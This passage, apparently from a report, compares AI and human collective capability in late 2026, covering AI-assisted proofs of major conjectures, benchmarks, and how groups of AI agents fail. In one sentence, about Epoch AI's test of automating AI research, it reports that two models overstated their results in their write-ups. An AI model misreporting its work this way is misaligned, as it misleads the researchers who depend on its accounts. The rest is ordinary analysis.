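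People also spend most of their thinking on things other than research, such as driving, gossip and deciding what to cook. This makes comparisons with all eight billion people misleading, but it also makes it easier for AI to overtake humanity in research. If the world has ten million researchers, their brains together do 10²² operations a second at Carlsmith's central figure, a tenth of what the world's AI chips could do at their peak by the end of 2026. AI could therefore match the computing power of researchers' brains several years before it matched everyone's, if companies chose to use the chips that way.

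Companies also need chips for training, but this is a weaker objection because those chips can run copies of the finished model once training ends. People also spend years learning, and the eight billion includes every schoolchild.

Diminishing returns are a more serious problem. Ten times as many researchers probably wouldn't make ten times as many discoveries, and AI copies might also coordinate badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that companies could run fewer but more capable copies, or let each copy think for longer, instead of using all their extra computing power to run more copies. The gain could be large, since in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues.

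They conclude that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, though with less progress in fields that depend on slow experiments. This could happen even if returns to research effort diminish steeply. Suppose the pace of progress only doubles each time research effort grows tenfold. Progress at ten times today's pace would require about 2,000 times today's effort. Starting from the point where AI's effort equals humanity's, AI would reach that level in about two and a half years if its effort grew 25-fold a year, and in about four years if it grew 7.5-fold a year. The calculation assumes that this growth continues and that more thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories. The second assumption is doubtful in fields such as medicine.

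### Altman's forecast for 2028

For Altman's forecast to come true, AI's "intellectual capacity" must be larger than humanity's by the end of 2028.

If capacity means arithmetic, the forecast is probably wrong. At Carlsmith's central figure for the computing power needed to match a brain, AI would have about 8% of the combined total at the end of 2028. To reach half, the stock of chips would have to grow almost ninefold a year from the end of 2026, more than three times its recent rate. If the stock grows at the expected rate, the forecast would come true only if a computer could match a brain with less than about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers figures that low plausible, so the forecast could still be right.

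The forecast will almost certainly come true if capacity is measured in words. Under the same assumptions as before, AI would write nearly seven billion words a second in 2028 even if only a fifth of the chips wrote text. That would be about 80% of all the words that people speak and AI writes. But word count is a poor measure of intellectual capacity, because repeating a sentence adds as much to the total as writing a new one.

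The forecast is also plausible if capacity means research effort as MacAskill and Moorhouse define it. At 25-fold growth a year, AI would need to do 1/625 of humanity's research effort at the end of 2026 to match humanity two years later. With ten million human researchers, that is the work of 16,000 people. At 7.5-fold growth a year, AI would need to do the work of about 180,000. If the leading developers can run 100 million copies, every 550 copies would need to contribute as much as one researcher to reach that higher figure.

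Altman's phrase most naturally covers all kinds of mental work, and this is the hardest version to judge. With a fifth of the chips in 2028, companies could run about 670 million copies, which would work as many hours as 2.8 billion full-time employees. That is not far below the number of employed people in the world, so whether AI had more than half of the capacity would depend mainly on how much an hour of its work was worth compared with a person's. On some tasks a copy might do in a minute what takes a person a week, but Epoch AI's tests suggest that on others it still can't do the job to an employer's satisfaction, however long it works.

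## What has AI achieved that humanity as a whole had not?

Problems that people have tried and failed to solve test AI's thinking more directly than counts of its operations or words, which can't establish the value of that thinking. If mathematicians have looked for a proof for a century without finding one, humanity's realised performance on that task is zero, and an AI that finds one has exceeded it.

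This test favours AI, because a list of open problems contains only problems that people have failed to solve. An AI that solves none of them still ties with humanity. A fair comparison must also include tasks that people can already do.

AI's successes with open problems are very recent. No language model had settled even a somewhat famous one before May 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In July a model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

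### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and it stayed open for 167 years. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below any given number, and the hypothesis limits the formula's error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

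In its technical form, the hypothesis says that an infinite set of numbers, the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one line. No one had solved the full problem, but over several decades mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros are on the line. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced that a research version of Claude had attempted the whole problem and failed, but had raised this figure to 67.2%. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), by November AI had also proved that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line.

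On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his account. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His published timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the decisive work took about six weeks.

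Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have proved the Riemann Hypothesis alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Claude's failure in August partly supports this, although the model may have improved by November. But no mathematician had proved it without AI either, so the proof shows that one person working with Claude could do something that humanity had not done without Claude. It is weaker evidence about what Claude could do alone.

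The proof also relies heavily on the work of earlier mathematicians. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than an ordinary paper. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people care about. Experts had already vetted a Lean version of the Riemann Hypothesis, and a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,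 Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

A group of 30,000 experts could write the proof's 17 million lines if each wrote about 570. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version with only about 76,000 lines. So if people could not have found this proof, the reason is more likely to be the difficulty of the ideas than the amount of writing.

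If the task is to establish that the hypothesis is true, AI has completed it, which had not been done before. If the task is to explain why the hypothesis is true, nobody has finished. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

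### Permanents and waves

People had less to do with the proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which calculations have shortcuts. The main example is the permanent of a square table of numbers:

$$\mathrm{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

To calculate the permanent of a table, one multiplies together one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, and adds up the products for every possible choice. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the permanent is $ad + bc$. The determinant, which many people learn at school, is $ad - bc$. In larger tables too, the only difference is that the determinant subtracts some of the products.

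A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. Shortcuts let a computer find the determinant in a few thousand operations. The best known methods for the permanent take about $2^n$ steps for an $n$-by-$n$ table, or about a million for this one, and the number doubles with each extra row. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no good shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires eventually exceeds $n^k$ for every fixed $k$.

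People made little progress on this for over 40 years. The best lower bound anyone had proved for the permanent was of the order of $n^2 \log n$, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is hardly more than the number of entries in the table. Anthropic's proof, which appeared on 23 November 2026, raises the bound to

$$2^{\,c\,(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $c$, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. If $c$ were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, this would exceed $n^2$ once $n$ passed 256, and $n^3$ once $n$ passed about 134 million. It settles Valiant's conjecture but leaves a vast gap. At $n$ = 134 million, the bound would be about $2^{81}$ steps, while the best known method takes around $2^{134{,}000{,}000}$.

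Claude is the only named author of the 70-page paper. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research model discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI released its own Lean-checked proof about four hours later. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

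This makes it hard to credit the result to one gifted person's guidance, as Marcus could with the Riemann hypothesis. People had not neglected the problem, either. Aaronson says that experts had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. 张 cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who thinks the proofs go far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques.

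Neither AI nor humans had solved P versus NP itself as of 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Varun Kanade of Oxford told New Scientist that solving it will take new methods. But Mowshowitz reports that one prediction market's odds of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week or so, which he considers an overreaction.

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. It says that waves may pile up into a high peak at one moment but must be considerably smoother on average over a period of time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it for waves in two dimensions in 2020, but it remained open in higher dimensions.

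OpenAI's models found a general proof on 18 October 2026 and formalized it in Lean the next day. OpenAI published both versions that month with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles all the remaining dimensions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had been advancing one dimension at a time and had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

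### How much of a result was already humanity's?

An AI that completes a proof may be adding the last few steps to an argument that people had mostly built. The question of how much people had already done came up most sharply over quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used such theories for decades, but nobody had proved that the equations define a consistent mathematical theory in four dimensions. In the 1980s, Tadeusz Bałaban published a long series of papers on bounding the quantities in a simplified version of the theory, defined on a grid, as the grid becomes finer.

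On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on. The proof solves only half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The other half, which concerns the mass of the theory's lightest particle, was still open in late November.

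Suppose a proof has 20 hard steps and people have already published 17 of them. An AI that supplies the last three has done 15% of the steps, yet it scores 1 on the task and humanity scores 0. These scores are fair because everyone else could read the same 17 steps and nobody had finished. The AI has therefore still exceeded humanity's realised performance. But the earlier work makes it more likely that people could have finished too, with better organisation or a few more years, so it weakens any claim that AI exceeds humanity's potential.

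People were already close to solving another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is the question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. In September an OpenAI system found that they can. A mathematician in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, stresses the earlier human research. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. Without OpenAI's attempt, the problem might have stayed open for only a few more months.

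### AI against organised people

In 2025, Epoch AI compared AI with teams of people on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. About 40 people, a mix of strong undergraduates and specialists, worked in eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access for 23 questions. The average team solved 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model of the time, solved 22%. Between them, the eight teams solved 35%, so the model did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined.

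Forty people worked for four and a half hours each, a total of 180 hours, or almost eight hours per question, but the teams spent much of this time duplicating one another's work. With one coordinator and a few weeks, they would probably have solved far more.

AI would now almost certainly beat the 2025 teams. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a harder set of questions that Epoch AI added after the competition, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score when Epoch AI launched that set in July 2025 was about 5%. No team has attempted Tier 4 under similar conditions, so there is no direct comparison.

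However, FrontierMath can't show that AI has exceeded humanity as a whole, because a mathematician wrote each question and already knows the answer. On this benchmark, AI can outperform people only in speed or in how many fields one system can cover.

Hurricane forecasting is a better test in this respect, because nobody knows the answer in advance and the US National Hurricane Center has worked for decades to improve its forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts through 6 September of the 2026 season. The model predicted the paths of storms more accurately, with errors up to 30% smaller for forecasts five days ahead. It was only about as accurate as the center at predicting how strong storms would be.

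The center's forecasters already use AI models and rank DeepMind's among their best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). They could therefore have nearly matched its accuracy on storm paths by copying its forecasts, at least when those arrived in time. Nobody knew at the start of the season that copying would be the best policy, but the case still suggests that people with a good AI tool can do worse than the tool alone.

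AI has not surpassed humans at forecasting world events. The best systems are about level with superforecasters, and none has reliably beaten prediction markets. Humans and AI both did badly at forecasting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus users expected a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July had expected one in the 2040s. According to Williams, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Claude, asked about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, gave a probability of 0.05%. These were different questions, and one surprise is weak evidence about general skill, but Claude's ability to help prove the theorem evidently didn't give it much insight into when the proof would come.

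### Where AI still falls short of ordinary people

People have recently invented better ways to train AI, so AI's attempts to do the same can fall short of theirs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

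Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. This problem will recur, because each new model is trained on more of what people have discovered.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on a more open-ended kind of research, using two questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are a tiny sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of rival answers to their own questions. Still, the contrast with mathematics makes sense, because an AI can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether a step is valid, while no program can determine whether an experiment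 was worth doing.

AI also makes mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) has 544 such questions, which its designers built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly on every repeat and on close variants of the question, the average fell to 86%. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on image questions than on text questions.

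The designers started from known failures, so models probably do better on everyday questions than these figures suggest. But small error rates add up over long tasks, as they did for the crowd that lost to Kasparov. A mathematical AI can work despite such errors because the checker rejects its bad steps, but a system that books travel or reads X-rays often has no equivalent check.

Controlling a body is even harder for today's general-purpose models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same company as the models that settled local smoothing, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

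These failures show that AI in late 2026 can outperform everyone at some tasks and still do worse than a single research team, or an ordinary person, at others. The failures may not last. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August but helped to prove it in November.

### From solved problems to humanity's potential

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. He has a good case if AI is compared with what humanity has actually achieved in proving theorems. Whether AI has also exceeded what humanity could have achieved depends on how hard people had tried.

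Suppose specialists have spent a total of 5,000 working years on a problem without solving it. The benchmark of Genewein and colleagues would allow perhaps 30,000 experts ten years, which is 300,000 working years. Assume that every working year has the same chance of success, and that at the start all values of this chance seemed equally likely. If $T$ is the effort so far and $E$ the new effort, the probability that the larger group would fail as well is:

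$$\frac{T}{T+E} = \frac{5{,}000}{305{,}000} \approx 1.6\%$$

On these assumptions, an AI that solves the problem has done something people would almost certainly have managed with a much bigger effort. But if there is also an even chance that no amount of such work would succeed, perhaps because nobody can keep enough of the argument in mind at once, the probability of failure rises from 1.6% to about 51%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the choice of assumption, and we can't tell from the record of past failure which assumption is right.

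An unfinished human proof could provide better evidence. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who was trying to prove the same generalised hypothesis without AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). Mathematicians using AI reported problems within about eight hours, and the draft still lacks the statement and proof of its central theorem. If Masullo repairs it, the Riemann hypothesis will have been within one person's reach, and so well within humanity's potential, but his failure would be weak evidence about what thousands of well-organised mathematicians could have done.

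The number of AI's results may be stronger evidence than the fame of any one of them. OpenAI released 372 at once on 6 October, according to Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years. Torres notes that most of the results came from a single prompt. Suppose an ideally organised humanity would have had an 80% chance of solving each problem in ten years. It would have solved about 298 on average and, if the chances were independent, almost certainly not all 372. So AI might have exceeded what people could have done across the whole set, even if they could probably have solved any given problem in it.

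That calculation is biased because it covers only the 372 problems that AI solved. OpenAI's models may have failed at many others, some of which people could have solved in the same ten years. A fair comparison would require the full list of attempts.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Mowshowitz reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that sceptics could say AI had earlier solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including building better AI. Williams raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding.

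Training methods can help decide between them, because researchers can definitely test whether a new method works. So far the evidence favours Williams, since the two models that Epoch AI could test cleanly fell far short of the human method. But both models are older than the ones that proved VP ≠ VNP, and a training experiment takes much longer than checking a proof by computer.

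## Do groups of AI systems lose capability the way human groups do?

A model that can't match a research team alone might do so when working with other models. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo argues that anyone who trains an AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. He calls the result a "collective AGI", a group of generally intelligent AIs that work together much as people do. Genewein and colleagues consider such groups a plausible route from AGI to superintelligence, and give the example of a fully automated corporation.

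There are good reasons to expect AI groups to lose less capability than human groups. People in groups hold back effort, keep facts to themselves and compete for status, while copies of one model with the same instructions have no obvious reason to do so. Copies could also exchange far more information than people can. Genewein and colleagues point out that human organisations need many layers of management partly because people communicate so slowly, whereas an AI chief executive might be able to "talk" to every employee. Ngo adds that a collective AGI could redesign its own organisation, which is much easier than redesigning a brain.

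Neither source expects the losses to disappear. Ngo thinks members of a collective AGI might have different goals, and one large mind would probably work more efficiently than several small ones. In his example, a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. Genewein and colleagues note that human groups benefit from specialists as well as from doing more work at once, and say it is an open question how far a group of nearly identical models could benefit in the same ways.

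### Two million agents on a forum

The largest test so far took place on Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents write posts and reply to one another. For *Superminds Test* (April 2026), researchers posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam there, using accounts that looked like ordinary agents. They counted a question as solved if the discussion as a whole reached the right answer.

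Moltbook's agents solved 0.14% of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that commonly power them, solved 15.7% on its own. The agents did worse mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no replies. On the 35 questions that did get replies, the discussions reached the right answer three times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right seven times. That difference is too small to prove much, but the results showed no sign that discussion helped.

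The researchers then ran a test similar to a hidden profile, posting 103 school arithmetic problems with the necessary facts scattered among comments from different accounts. Ninety-three of the posts got no outside replies. But 11 of the 12 replies that attempted an answer were correct, so the agents could combine other accounts' facts when they tried. By contrast, human groups in hidden-profile experiments talk at length but still overlook the facts that matter.

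In an even simpler test, the agents' task was to continue a count, for example by replying "8" to "7". Fifty posts received 17 replies, and six of those gave the right next number.

These results show that a huge population of capable agents doesn't automatically become a capable group. They are much weaker evidence of what the same agents could do if somebody organised them, because no agent on Moltbook had a job to do or anything to gain from answering. Humanity would probably also score badly if we judged it by the replies to exam questions on a social network. The largest loss came from agents not taking part, and copies with shared aims should avoid that kind of loss.

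### When a team beats one agent

Most companies that use groups of agents give them a shared task and a structure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program simply put their results together. In the others, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined these two methods. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation.

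The table shows the average share of tasks completed by a single agent, by the best of the four kinds of team and by the worst:

| Kind of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

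Only financial analysis shows a large gain. The small gains elsewhere could easily be due to chance, especially as the table gives the gain for whichever of four teams scored best.

The first and last rows differ because of how well the work divides. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to craft. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up effort that the task needed.

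This looks like the process loss that Steiner described, but in the rope-pulling experiments each person who joined a team added their own strength. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents about the same total computing budget, so each member of a larger team could think less. Their results therefore show that dividing a fixed computing budget among several agents often wastes some of it. They don't show that a second agent with its own full budget would add nothing.

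The effort spent on coordination also grew faster than the teams did. According to the curve Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted, doubling a team from five agents to ten would roughly triple the number of turns it needs. They tested no more than nine agents, so this is weak evidence about teams of thousands.

In November, Wu, Liang and Hu had teams of up to 32 agents build web applications, such as an online shop and a library system (*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, 2026). The number of tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. Wu and colleagues treat eight as the most efficient size, but tokens per agent is a strange measure of efficiency. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build a shop and eight agents use 60,000 each, the average falls by 40% but the total rises to 480,000. Total use also kept rising with team size in their experiments,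 so the larger teams were worth having only if they produced better or faster work.

### How teams of agents fail

Teams of AI agents fail in several of the ways that human committees do. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result.

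*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from agents forecasting events. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Better models may not be enough to prevent this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. In an earlier version of the work, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises, the researchers tried to improve the agents' organisation by defining their roles more clearly and changing how they were coordinated, but these measures alone were insufficient.

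It is harder to say whether agents fail more often than people would. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that many agent failures mirror those of human teams but can be more common among agents. A taxonomy of failures can't establish how the rates compare, because nobody gave human teams the same tasks.

### The same mistakes

Copies that share everything also share their blind spots. If the errors of $N$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the votes are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

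$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this formula to repeated attempts by one model at competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and a billion would be equivalent to only 3.3.

The formula describes how much the vote varies by chance, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that something the members share, such as their training, can also limit the majority's accuracy, no matter how large the group is. The shared laboratory report limited the panel's accuracy in the same way.

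*Model Capability Dominates* found that giving the copies different instructions, such as "try small cases first" and "work backwards", didn't help.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

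Random choice is a lenient comparison, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to choose them too. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on their mistakes more than inaccurate ones did, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. If this continues, models' votes will become less independent as the models improve.

Some recent tests show how much these shared errors limit the accuracy of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models that were each right about 82% of the time would have reached 91% by voting if their errors had been independent.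 They reached 83%, probably because they often relied on the same ambiguous or misleading evidence.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that no model solved. No method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score above 95% on that set.

Even below that ceiling, it is hard to know which model to trust for a given question. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of automating that choice, and each either barely beat always using the best model or did worse.

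Shared errors may also limit how many different ideas a group of models can produce. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Responses to the same request by the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses by different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

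Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study had no proper baseline. Any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format, and they found that 20–32% of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8. However, pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When the critics asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Changing the instructions made the responses to their requests more varied.

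The critics also point out that neither study compared the models with people. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett made that comparison in 2025 and found that models' responses on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. This is the best evidence that a weakness of human groups is worse in AI groups. A thousand people with different lives may come up with more ideas than a thousand copies of one model, even if the model is more creative than any of them.

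Shared errors matter less where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, because then only one member of the group has to find the right answer. With a reliable checker, the 15 models in the Colombian test would have scored 98.4% instead of 84.3%.

Chen's ceiling applies only when a group selects an answer that one member gave alone, so agents can exceed it by building on one another's work. Human groups sometimes exceed their apparent potential in the same way.

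### Debate inside one model

A single model may already have some of the benefits of a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Their reasoning read more like a conversation than that of similar models not trained to do this, with more questions, suggestions, agreement and disagreement. It became more conversational as problems got harder. A statistical analysis suggested that this conversational style accounts for part of the models' advantage in accuracy, both directly and by encouraging useful habits such as checking earlier steps.

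This correlation could arise simply because good reasoning involves doubt, which looks like an argument when written down. But Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, say that deliberately strengthening the conversation confirmed that it causes the improvement. They add that nobody trained the models to argue with themselves, and that the habit grew when training rewarded only correct answers. This fits the card puzzle experiment, in which groups of students solved the puzzle far more often than students working alone.

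Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that intelligence is social and that the most capable AI will therefore be a society rather than a single giant mind. The result could also support the opposite conclusion. If one model can hold a debate in its own memory, it gets the benefits of disagreement without sending messages, and a team of separate agents has less to add. That would help explain why using a team tended to stop helping in the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. However, an internal debate can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

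Evans and colleagues also argue that developers should put as much effort into designing institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They compare today's reasoning models to a town hall meeting, with a single conversation and no division of labour. A courtroom works better because it has fixed roles, such as judge, attorney and jury, that don't depend on who fills them. An agent with a hard problem could set up a group of copies, give them roles, and dissolve the group when the work is done.

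The evidence for this proposal is mixed. In the Google-led study, teams that checked their members' work made about 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams that only pooled their results made about 5% more. Yet teams with a coordinator completed no more tasks on average than single agents. Wu and colleagues tested a structure modelled on a surgical team, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and limits how much they talk to one another. It was similar to existing systems in quality of work and number of tokens used, but took longer.

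Giving agents different roles also doesn't make their errors independent. If the judge and both attorneys run on the same model, all three may overlook the same flaw in the case. An institution for agents would probably need different models, separate evidence or outside checks.

### AI's realised and potential performance

Groups of AI systems therefore have a realised and a potential performance, as human groups do. The 15 models in the Colombian test scored 84.3% by voting. They could have scored at least 90.5% if they had identified the best model beforehand. Their potential may have been higher, but 98.4% is not a fair estimate because it relies on picking the right model for each question in hindsight.

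AI's potential should be easier to explore than humanity's. Kim, Gu and colleagues could test the same models on the same tasks under five kinds of organisation, because an agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last. People remember answers, get tired and may refuse to follow new rules. A company that finds a better way to organise its agents can apply it to all of them at once, so AI groups may close the gap between realised and potential performance much faster than human institutions do.

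The groups of AI systems tested so far probably perform far below AI's potential. Nearly all the experiments used agents that communicate in text, so they didn't test the very fast exchange of information that leads people to expect copies to cooperate so well. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that agents might one day share their internal states directly, which could make coordination much easier. Sharing internal states wouldn't stop identical copies from making the same mistakes. Training different models to avoid this problem would change the group's members as well as its organisation.

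A fair comparison should measure both human and AI groups as they now work, or both at their best. Suppose a country's tax experts score 60 at finding errors in a new tax law as they now work, and could score 90 if they were organised as well as possible. A group of AI agents scores 70 as companies now run it, and could score 85. AI leads by 10 points as the groups now work, but would trail by 5 if both were at their best. Comparing the best possible AI group with the existing experts would give AI a 25-point lead, while comparing today's AI group with ideally organised experts would put AI 20 points behind.

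Mixed comparisons can still be informative when the disadvantaged side wins. If the AI group scored 95 as companies now run it, it would have exceeded the experts' potential despite being poorly organised, and organising it better could only increase its lead.

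## How should humanity be measured when it uses AI?

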